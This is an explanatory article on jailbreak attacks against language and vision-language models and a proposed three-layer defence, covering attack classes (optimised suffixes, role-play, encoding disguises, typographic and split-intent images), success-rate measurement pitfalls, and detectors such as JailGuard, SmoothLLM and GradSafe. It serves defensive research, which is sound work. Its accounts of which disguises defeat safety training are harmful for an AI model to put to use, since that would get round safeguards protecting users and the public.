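# A three-layer defence against jailbreaks of language and vision-language models

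## Jailbreaks in text and images, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help writing a phishing email or building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the forbidden content anyway. Vision-language models (VLMs) accept images along with text, so attackers can use images as well as text to jailbreak them.

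*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on language and vision-language models and proposes one defence for both, which screens the input, trains safety into the weights, and steers and checks the output. The field's main measure of whether such a defence works is the attack success rate, which means different things in different papers.

### What counts as a jailbreak

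Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, give a compact formal definition. Take a model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a function JUDGE that decides whether an answer fulfils the goal. The attacker looks for a prompt P such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\mathrm{True}.$$

The prompt P can be any string of tokens, readable or not. The definition includes a grader, JUDGE, which can be a person or a model, so whether something is a jailbreak always depends on somebody's standard of harm. For VLMs, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prompt with a text-image pair and lets the attacker choose both.

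Prompt injection is a related term, and its usage is not settled. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow the security organisation OWASP in treating a jailbreak as one form of prompt injection. When thinking about defences, it helps to separate the two by what the attacker wants. In an injection, the attacker hijacks a system's instructions, often by planting text in material that the system will read. Mao and colleagues use the term "agent jailbreak" for a case in which a user asks a shopping agent for twenty apples and an attacker gets it to add ten bananas. But the altered order breaks no safety rule and contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to detect.

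A hallucination is a mistake that a model makes without being attacked, typically on unfamiliar or incomplete input, while a jailbreak needs an attacker who designs the input. The survey by Chen and colleagues draws this distinction in a later chapter, but its background chapter describes jailbreaking as a kind of structural hallucination, unavoidable because no model can be free of error. The later account is better, because a model can get a date wrong without having been jailbroken, and the impossibility of perfect factual accuracy does not show that refusals must fail. Hallucination can still distort the measurement of jailbreaks, because a model under attack may produce confident nonsense, and a grader that mistakes this for real help will overstate the attack's success.

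### How an image reaches the language model

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes most VLMs as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector, which in the open model LLaVA is a small multilayer network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image vectors and text tokens together and writes its answer.

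Much of the safety training was done on text, so an image can carry the same meaning as a forbidden sentence but be encoded as vectors unlike any the model learned to refuse. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) connects this with "mismatched generalization", the older idea that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. *MMAligner* (2026) reports a matching pattern in models' internal representations, where most unsafe text falls on the refusing side of a boundary but unsafe combinations of image and text shift to the other side.

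Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured the behaviour in ten VLMs. They took 472 harmful intents and presented each as a plain text request, as a picture, and as words rendered inside an image. The images came with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models. Its last column gives the rates when the harmful picture was paired with an unrelated, harmless question, where a refusal is an error.

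| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful picture, neutral instruction | Harmful words in image, neutral instruction | Harmful picture, harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% | 3.5% |

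All ten models refused rendered words more often than pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the text the model can recover from the image. They also found an average of 88 neurons per model whose removal cut refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points, while the same search on images found between zero and nine. The last three models in the table are natively multimodal, so building a model for images from the start does not by itself close the gap. Part of the gap may arise because a picture is more ambiguous than a sentence, and a model that fails to recognise the activity shown has no reason to refuse it.

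### The main kinds of attack

Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that an algorithm adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. The standard example is GCG, from 2023, whose suffixes can also work on models other than the one they were optimised on.

Fluent rewriting is less conspicuous. A person or a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, using persuasion or a fictional setting. In role-play, the target model is told to play a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply. Fixed characters have become less effective. Luo and Han tried three well-known ones on GPT-4o, with five queries for each of 100 harmful requests, and none obtained a harmful answer. Without any attack, the requests succeeded in 7% of cases.

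Attacks that disguise or encode text hide its meaning in a form the model can decode but safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher, a coding exercise or a rarely used language. These attacks have remained more effective. In the same experiments, one disguise template succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, using 36 queries for each.

Images add three more classes of jailbreak. Typographic attacks, of which FigStep is the best known, put the harmful words in the picture and leave only a bland instruction in the text. Perturbed images contain pixel changes, often too small for a person to notice, that push the language model towards a harmful answer, much as an optimised suffix does in text. Split-intent attacks spread the meaning over both channels, so that a harmless question becomes harmful only when read together with the image, and a filter that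 checks only the text finds nothing harmful. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in pilot studies that models respond safely to such requests much less often than to openly unsafe text (*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*).

### What the attacker can see and do

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. White-box methods can also be used against closed models, because an attacker can build a prompt or image on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

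A single-turn attack uses one message, while a multi-turn attack uses a conversation. The best-known multi-turn attack, Crescendo, begins harmlessly and builds on the model's own earlier replies. Luo and Han study only black-box, single-turn attacks by the user, arguing that whatever works there also works for an attacker with more access. That is true of attacks, but a defence's success in this setting is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who has the model's weights or can hold a long conversation.

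Attacks also differ in whether they target a particular defence. Attackers prepare a fixed attack without regard to the defence it meets, but optimise an adaptive attack against that specific defence. Adaptive attacks do not require white-box access, since a black-box attacker can adapt by trial and error. Chao and colleagues hold that a proper test of a defence must use adaptive attacks. Prompts transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how badly the defence can fail, so even if old prompts rarely succeed, new attacks may succeed often once attackers start studying the defence.

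### Attack success rate

In its simplest form, the attack success rate (ASR) is successes divided by attempts. Chen and colleagues define it this way for both text and images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) use the same ratio in *HarmBench*, with the model set to give its single most likely continuation so that each test case has one answer. They found that the number of tokens the model may write still shifts the rate by up to 30% under keyword-based grading, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

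Many papers count requests instead, and call a request broken if any of N attempts succeeds. In the notation of Luo and Han,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{1\le n\le N} I(Q_{d,n}),$$

where D is the set of harmful requests, Q with subscripts d and n is the n-th attempt at request d, and I equals 1 when the grader counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of ten requests and gets five harmful answers out of fifty. The per-attempt ASR is 10%, however those five answers are distributed. The any-of-five ASR is 50% if they fall on five different requests, but only 10% if they all fall on one.

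For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. With 392 attempts, the number a 2023 paper allowed for its own attack, the chance is 98%. That paper reported 89% success for its attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the 89% allowed 392 responses per request while the 31% allowed one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

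The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, which real models do not respect. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests, with no attack applied, under growing query budgets:

| Queries per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% | 11% | 9% |

The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 7% at five queries to 11% at eighty. If every request had been equally likely to succeed on each query, it would have reached about 69%. Presumably a few requests are close to what the model will answer, and repetition does little for the rest. On Vicuna, an older and weakly protected model, repetition alone succeeds for nearly every request.

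Other experiments on Llama 2 found much higher rates. Nguyen and colleagues asked it 50 plain requests 100 times each and got an ASR of 50%, although the same grader had given 0% for single attempts. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests, at a setting that makes the output much more random, and got 83%. The 9%, 50% and 83% figures are all any-of-N rates for unmodified requests to models of one family, but the studies differ in their requests, graders and sampling, which the percentages alone don't show.

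Luo and Han partly address this by allowing every attack in a group the same number of queries, whether those are repeats or variants. Chouldechova and colleagues add that any new attack scored on its best of N tries should first beat plain repetition. These measurements all concern text, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

### Graders, over-refusal and test sets

The crudest grader searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other graders are classifiers fine-tuned on labelled answers, or general language models that score an answer against written criteria. The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues scored one translation attack at 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as grader.

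The effect of such errors follows from a short formula in Chouldechova and colleagues. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, and FPR the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. For one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one worked example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The same can happen when comparing a model with and without a defence, if the defence changes the style of the answers.

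A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a defence also needs a test for over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests. The hard cases are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Chao and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused donations. They concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline.

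Six test sets recur in the literature:

| Test set | Modality | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Text | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts |
| HarmBench | Text and images | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving an image |
| MM-SafetyBench | Text and images | 5,040 items in 13 safety scenarios |
| JailBreakV-28K | Text and images | 28,000 items covering many attack strategies |
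| XSTest | Text | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, for over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | Text | Harmless requests near the safety boundary, for over-refusal |

Labels of "harmful" in a test set may be unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier benchmark had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. There is also a shortage of images for testing over-refusal. The two test sets devoted to it contain only text, although some VLMs refuse an innocent question when it comes with a harmful-looking picture.

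## What the three-layer framework claims

Chen and colleagues outline three layers of "unified defense principles" in one sentence of their abstract. The perception layer detects attacks by "variant-consistency and gradient-sensitivity", the generation layer consists of "safety-aware decoding and output review", and the parameter layer is "adversarially augmented preference alignment".

The perception layer screens the input. A variant-consistency detector makes altered copies of a request, collects the model's answers to them, and flags the request if the answers differ too much. A gradient-sensitivity detector computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's output, and looks for a pattern typical of harmful requests.

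The parameter layer is safety training. In preference alignment, developers collect judgements about which of a model's answers are better, then train the model to give more answers like those. Chen and colleagues don't define "adversarially augmented", but it presumably means that the training data include jailbreak attempts.

The generation layer works on the answer. Safety-aware decoding shifts the choice of tokens towards a refusal as the model writes. In output review, a model checks the finished answer before the user receives it.

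### What the survey contains

The paper is a literature review and reports no experiments. Chen and colleagues don't mention the three layers after the abstract. Their chapter on defences divides the methods for text into prompt-level, model-level and detection-based defences, but gives the detection-based class only one sentence and no section. It divides the methods for images into prompt perturbation, response evaluation and fine-tuning, and the conclusion returns to these image classes. The evaluation chapter defines measures such as attack success rate and lists six test sets, but doesn't apply them. The survey therefore doesn't measure how the three layers perform together.

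It does describe many of the parts. The table shows which examples the defence chapter gives for each mechanism named in the abstract.

| Mechanism | Example for text | Example for images |
|---|---|---|
| Variant consistency | SmoothLLM; JailGuard, under an earlier title | JailGuard |
| Gradient sensitivity | GradSafe | None |
| Safety-aware decoding | SafeDecoding, cited but not described | None |
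| Output review | Llama Guard, in one sentence | ECSO |
| Adversarially augmented preference alignment | Training on attack prompts and preference training, as separate methods | DRESS, which trains on written feedback |

The survey cites the same JailGuard paper under two titles. For the parameter layer, Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Deng and colleagues that generates attack prompts, trains the model to answer them safely, and uses the prompts that still work as patterns for new ones. They also describe preference training by Bai and colleagues from 2022. The abstract proposes combining the two, but the survey gives no example of a method that does so.

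The image half of the chapter closely follows an older survey, *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which had already used the same three classes for image defences and described DRESS, AdaShield, ECSO and JailGuard. Both surveys say, in nearly the same words, that perturbation defences complement fine-tuning and response evaluation, and that the three together make a comprehensive framework. Neither makes a fuller argument for combining them or offers a measurement to support the claim.

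### Hard cases for the three layers

Some defences, such as the gradient detector GradSafe, are hard to place in any scheme. GradSafe checks a prompt and either blocks it or lets it through, so it fits better in the perception layer, where the abstract puts gradient detection, than among the model-level defences, where Chen and colleagues put it. They define model-level defences as methods that leave the prompt alone and fine-tune the model, and GradSafe doesn't fine-tune anything.

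Newer detectors raise the same problem. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector that uses a model's hidden states, the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. The detector needs one pass through the model and no generated answer, and it uses the same architecture for text and images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) argues for looking inside the model because input filters and output classifiers typically target specific attacks and fail to generalise to new ones, while large external guard models take up memory and slow the system down.

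These detectors screen inputs, but they need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have. They may also need separate tuning for each model. Azov and colleagues compared shared settings with settings calibrated for each deployment and reported that calibration was needed.

JailGuard runs the model on altered copies of an input and compares the answers. Chen and colleagues treat it as a prompt defence. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) places it at the output level because it analyses answers. Both choices are defensible, since JailGuard judges the request by generating several answers to it. JailGuard also depends more on the model's own safety training than an ordinary input filter does, because it has no disagreement to detect if the model gives much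 the same harmful answer to every altered copy.

AdaShield is easier to classify, but the survey puts it in the wrong class. Jin and colleagues explain that a second language model and the target VLM refine a pool of defence prompts, using a small number of malicious queries. The system then puts the most suitable prompt from the pool in front of each input. Chen and colleagues write that this requires no fine-tuning of the VLM, yet they discuss it under fine-tuning, as Jin and colleagues had done. This may be because AdaShield does its optimising in advance, as training does. But it produces text and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it belongs with the defences that alter the input. In the same section, Chen and colleagues also list JailBreakV-28K, which is a test set, not a defence.

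ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") spans two layers. It relies on the VLM to recognise unsafe content in its own answers, and it replaces a suspect image with a written description so that the safety training on text can take effect. Chen and colleagues classify it as response evaluation, although it works by changing the input.

ECSO's effect also depends on whether there is an image. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests on five leading VLMs with harmful requests hidden in encoded text. ECSO left the attack success rate essentially unchanged for text-only requests. When the testers attached an irrelevant image, such as a blank canvas, the rate fell by up to 73 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that ECSO follows a different path when an image is present. The testers could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm this,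 but they found the same effect on three open-weight models that had no separate moderation. They present it as an observation about how parts of a pipeline interact and do not recommend decoy images as a defence.

One method in the survey needs two layers to work. Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on safety examples that contain a secret phrase, which trains it to respond safely when the phrase is present. The company running the model then adds the phrase to every user's input to trigger the safe response.

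### A sharper way to classify defences

Most of these cases can be settled by asking when a defence acts, what it reads, and what it can change. The table lists the answers for the methods discussed so far. Llama Guard represents guard classifiers, which are separate models that label a prompt, an image or an answer as safe or unsafe.

| Defence | When it acts | What it reads | What it can change | Layer |
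|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Before the answer | The prompt and the gradients it produces | Blocks the request | Perception |
| SALLIE | Before the answer | The model's hidden states | Flags the request | Perception |
| JailGuard | After trial answers | Answers to altered copies | Blocks the request | Perception |
| AdaShield | Before the answer | The request | Adds text to the input | Perception |
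| ECSO | After a first answer | The answer and the image | Replaces the image with text | Generation and perception |
| SafeDecoding | During the answer | Probabilities of the next token | Shifts the choice of token | Generation |
| Llama Guard, on outputs | After the answer | The request and the answer | Blocks the answer | Generation |
| Preference training with attack prompts | Before deployment | Training examples | Changes the weights | Parameter |

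More precisely, the perception layer contains defences that examine or alter the input before the system accepts the model's answer. The parameter layer contains defences that developers train or edit into the weights. The generation layer contains defences that steer the choice of tokens or check the finished output. JailGuard belongs to the perception layer because it classifies the request, even though it uses the model's answers to do so. ECSO still needs two entries, which seems right because it checks an answer and then rewrites the input.

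The column on what each defence reads is the most useful one for a developer who wants to combine defences. SALLIE, JailGuard and ECSO all depend on the hidden states or answers of the model they protect. GradSafe does too if the developer computes its gradients on that model. An attack that exploits a gap in the model's safety training might therefore also weaken these defences, although they nominally belong to another layer. A guard classifier with its own weights avoids that dependence, but it can still miss some of the same attacks as the protected model if developers trained both on similar examples.

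### Rival schemes

Other researchers classify defences differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) divides them into prompt-level and model-level, depending on whether they modify the protected model. AdaShield leaves the model unchanged, so it is prompt-level. But taken literally, this rule would also group a separate checker for finished answers with the prompt filters, so the classes reveal little about where in the process a defence acts. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) sorts defences by the stage of intervention into prompt-level, model-level, logit-based and training-time. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token.

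Liu and colleagues divide defences into four levels (input, encoder, generator and output) and, at each level, separate discriminative defences, which detect an attack, from transformative ones, which push the model towards a safe answer. The encoder level is an advantage for VLMs because an image has to pass through an encoder before the language model can use it. One method at this level, CIDER, removes noise from an image and measures how closely the image matches the text before and after. If the match changes by more than a set threshold, the model refuses the request. Another, Sim-CLIP, trains the image encoder to resist small adversarial changes to the picture. The three-layer framework puts CIDER under perception and Sim-CLIP under parameters, so it doesn't show that they protect the same component.

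The four levels also have a weakness, because the generator level groups fine-tuning with methods such as InferAligner, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs. A developer can switch off such an adjustment at run time but has to retrain or replace a model to undo fine-tuning. The three-layer scheme puts the two kinds of method in separate layers.

Luo and Han use six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. They separate blocking a request from rewriting it. This matters when several defences run together, because any one guard can reject the request, while modifications apply in sequence, so later ones work on text that earlier ones have changed. But their inference stage contains both gradient inspection and steered decoding, which the three-layer scheme separates. Some tools also fit more than one stage, such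 as WildGuard, a classifier that can check either inputs or outputs.

The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Three layers | Four levels of Liu and colleagues | Six stages of Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Input level, and detectors at the other levels that judge the request | Input guard, input modification, gradient inspection during inference |
| Parameter | Fine-tuning at the encoder and generator levels | Training |
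| Generation | Run-time steering at the generator level, and checks or rewriting of finished answers | Steered decoding during inference, output refinement, output guard |

Luo and Han describe their study as the first systematic test of defence combinations that they know of. They tested only input guards, input modification and output guards, the three stages that are easiest to apply in practice. The models already had some safety training, but Luo and Han did not compare different kinds of training or test steered decoding. Their experiments therefore cover part of what Chen and colleagues propose, and only for text.

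### The argument for combining the layers

Chen and colleagues never explain step by step why the layers should work better together. Their motive may be their claim that no model or fact-checking mechanism can be free of error. If that is right, output review can't be free of error either, so a developer has reason to want more than one defence, though combining several imperfect defences doesn't necessarily produce a strong one.

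A stack is several defences that run together on one model, where any one of them can block a jailbreak. A fuller argument would conclude that a stack of all three layers protects text and image models much better than any single layer, with acceptable drawbacks. The premises below are a reconstruction of what that conclusion needs, and Chen and colleagues do not state them in this form.

1. Each layer stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed.
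2. The layers fail on different inputs, so that one often catches what another misses.
3. An attacker who knows the stack cannot easily find an input that passes every layer.
4. Developers can build the same layers for images.
5. The stack blocks few enough harmless requests to remain useful.

The requirement that each layer stop some attacks is modest, and most of the material in the survey is relevant to it. Chen and colleagues summarise dozens of papers, many of which report that a single defence made some attacks succeed less often. But a layer that works well alone adds nothing to a stack if the other layers already block everything it blocks.

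How much a stack gains depends on how far the failures overlap. Write A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the events that a harmful request gets past the perception, parameter and generation layers. The chance that it gets past all three is

$$P(A_1)\cdot P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdot P(A_3\mid A_1,A_2).$$

The second factor is the chance that the model complies with a request that the input screen has missed, and the third is the chance that the generation layer then misses it too. Suppose each layer alone misses 20% of harmful requests. The stack misses 0.8% if the failures are independent, but 20% if all three layers miss the same requests. Testing each layer separately gives 20% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To find the overlap, a tester has to run the same attacks against all the layers and record which ones get through each.

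A defence that misses few attacks in a fixed set may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Repeating the same attack may achieve little on a well-defended request, but a capable attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt. The premise about an informed attacker therefore has to be tested separately, with adaptive attacks on the whole stack.

The survey contains conflicting hints on this point. Chen and colleagues repeat a 2023 conclusion by Jain and colleagues that attackers find it hard to adapt to simple defences, such as rewording the prompt or filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. But their chapter on attacks describes AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts that get past such filters, and PRP, which is designed to defeat both a guard model and the model it protects. PRP is more worrying for a stack of defences because researchers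 optimised it against two defences at once.

The survey gives little support for the premise about images. Its defence chapter has no image example for gradient detection or safety-aware decoding. A text method may also stop working on a VLM, since models that refuse a harmful sentence often answer when a picture carries the same meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest future research on defences that check the image and the text against each other. This would be most useful against split-intent attacks, in which neither the image nor the text looks harmful alone, but they propose no specific method.

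Combining layers that make different mistakes improves security but also increases over-refusal. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they block 2% when the mistakes all fall on the same requests, 5.9% when they are independent, and 6% when they never coincide. Liu and colleagues note that detectors often flag benign inputs as harmful, and give this as a reason for the growing interest in defences that steer the answer instead of blocking it.

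None of the measures in the survey by Chen and colleagues counts wrongly refused requests. Their "clean metric" for VLMs compares a model's descriptions of ordinary images with reference descriptions, so a model could do well on it and still refuse an innocent question about a kitchen knife.

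## Screening the input

Chen and colleagues propose two input signals, variant consistency and gradient sensitivity. These come from detectors published in 2023 and 2024 and tested on the models of that time. Perplexity filters, probes on hidden states and guard classifiers can also screen the input, and most of the recent tests on images are of guard classifiers.

### Comparing answers to altered copies

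A small change to the input can break many jailbreaks, because an optimised suffix or a perturbed image depends on its exact characters or pixels. An ordinary question, however, can still be understood with a typo in it. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect jailbreaks in text and images.

JailGuard first makes eight altered copies of the input. For text, it scatters punctuation, inserts filler strings, or translates the prompt into another language and back. The filler goes mainly into the sentences with the most repeated words, because role-play attacks tend to repeat a character's name and rules. For images, it rotates the picture, blurs it, or reduces the number of colours.

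The protected model answers every copy, and JailGuard converts each answer into a vector by averaging standard word vectors. It then computes the cosine similarity S between every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Row i of the resulting table shows how answer i compares with all N answers. Dividing the row by its sum gives a distribution Q. JailGuard compares the distributions for answers i and j with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

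$$D_{i,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)},\qquad Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_{m}S_{i,m}}.$$

JailGuard flags the input if the divergence between any pair of answers reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. Suppose two of three answers are identical. If the third has a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the largest divergence is about 0.005 and the input passes. If the third is a refusal with a similarity of 0.5, the largest divergence is about 0.22 and JailGuard flags the input. A separate rule flags any input for which the model refuses every copy, since eight refusals would otherwise look consistent.

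| | Text | Images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | MiniGPT-4 |
| Attack inputs | 4,000 | 400 |
| Harmless inputs | 6,000 | 600 |
| Attacks caught | 86.10% | 88.25% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 13.83% | 20.67% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.14% | 82.90% |

The false-alarm rate for images is derived from the precision that Zhang and colleagues report (the share of flagged inputs that were attacks). The best competing method they tested on images, the detection step of ECSO, caught only 34% of the attacks but flagged only about 5% of the harmless inputs.

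Half of the text attacks were prompt injections, so the 86% covers more than jailbreaks. The image attacks were 200 perturbed pictures and 200 typographic ones. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on the model. This makes the test harder because it leaves out requests the model would have refused without JailGuard. But they chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They warn that the settings are specific to each model and recommend tuning them again before deployment.

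JailGuard can mistake a harmless request for an attack when the answers naturally vary. For example, the model proposes different names each time it is asked to "Suggest some names for a friendly group" on a messaging app. JailGuard also missed mildly harmful questions that the model answered in every version, such as a story-writer's question about carrying valuables across a border unnoticed. Making more copies doesn't solve this. In a smaller test on text, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but for most alterations overall accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because answers to harmless requests also had more chances to differ. Eight copies used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per request, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices.

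Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who pads the prompt with repeated harmless words to draw the filler away from the attack. On 200 prompts, this lowered detection with one of the alterations from 90% to 84%. This is a weak adaptive test because the attacker only misleads the choice of sentences to alter. A more serious attacker would look for a prompt that still works after small changes, and a fluent rewrite of a request probably does.

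Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, had used altered copies of text in a simpler way two months earlier. SmoothLLM randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy, collects the answers, and has a grader mark each one as jailbroken or not. It then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side. If an attack survives alteration with probability p, independently in each of an odd number N of copies, it wins the vote with probability

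$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

An attack that survives in 30% of copies has about a 16% chance of winning the vote with five copies and 8% with eleven. For one that survives in 70%, the chance is 84% with five copies and 92% with eleven. Voting therefore makes fragile attacks less likely to succeed but robust ones more likely. In this calculation, p has to be the rate for the individual prompt, because an average over many prompts can mislead. If three prompts in ten survive every alteration and the other seven survive none, the average is 30%, and 30% of the attacks win the vote however many copies SmoothLLM makes.

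Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes cut the attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. Their formal guarantee assumes this kind of fragility, with a suffix failing once at least k of its characters differ and working otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for SmoothLLM. Neither guarantee helps much against a persuasive story, which has no suffix and which the model can still understand with a tenth of its letters wrong. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as effective against GCG but only moderately effective against fluent rewriting, with an unfavourable trade-off in ordinary performance.

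### Gradients and hidden states

To detect harmful prompts, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. On some of the weights, harmful prompts produce gradients that resemble each other and differ from those of harmless prompts. A plausible reason is that a model trained to refuse needs much the same change to comply with any harmful request.

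To find these weights in Llama 2 7B, Xie and colleagues used just two harmful and two harmless reference prompts. They cut the gradient matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns and averaged the harmful gradients in each to get a reference. They then kept the rows and columns on which harmful prompts were more similar to the reference than harmless ones by a margin above 1. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so on everything they kept, the harmless gradients pointed on average away from the harmful ones. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed. The score of a new prompt x is its average similarity to the references:

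$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(g_c(x),r_c\big),$$

where C is the set of rows and columns kept, g is the new prompt's gradient on each of them and r is the stored reference. GradSafe flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

With that threshold, GradSafe caught 66.7% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, and 95.0% of those in XSTest, whose prompts are short and simple. The first version of Llama Guard, which its developers fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, caught 39.6% and 82.5%. GradSafe also flagged about 13% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so these figures largely measure how well the systems detect harmful requests, many of which are not disguised.

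The method needs access to the weights of whichever model computes the gradients. A company could run it on an open model in front of a closed one, but the signal would then reflect what the open model refuses. A developer could also compute gradients in a VLM, but references taken from harmful text may not match harmful pictures. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because Li and colleagues found many neurons that support refusals of harmful text and almost none that do so for images.

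A probe on hidden states is cheaper because it needs no gradient. It reads the vector h of hidden states at a chosen layer and, in the simplest case, computes

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where developers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review and test of guardrails for text, describe several variants. HSF uses a small neural network in place of the linear formula, and JBShield compares hidden states with those of known jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues did not include either in their tests.

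A probe can only detect distinctions that are present in the hidden states. According to *MMAligner*, many unsafe combinations of image and text look safe from the text alone. A probe fitted only to text would miss them, so a VLM needs a probe trained on images and text together. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) presents FlowGuard, a detector that uses information inside the model, and reports that it lowered the success rates of text, visual and cross-modal attacks. Two of those attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. The main results come from FlowGuard's own developers and are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak protection.

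### Perplexity filters and later tests on text

A perplexity filter checks whether a prompt reads like normal language. For a prompt of n tokens, a language model's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict. The gibberish in GCG suffixes scores high, so a developer can block prompts above some threshold.

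The choice of threshold greatly affects what a filter blocks, and two teams that used nearly the same rule to set it got very different results. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in JailbreakBench. Their filter let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from the eight other attacks tested, though it had the lowest false-alarm rate of all the guardrails in the test. Zhang and colleagues scored short windows of text and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in another set of harmful requests. Their filter caught 99.43% of attacks but let only 5.77% of harmless prompts through.

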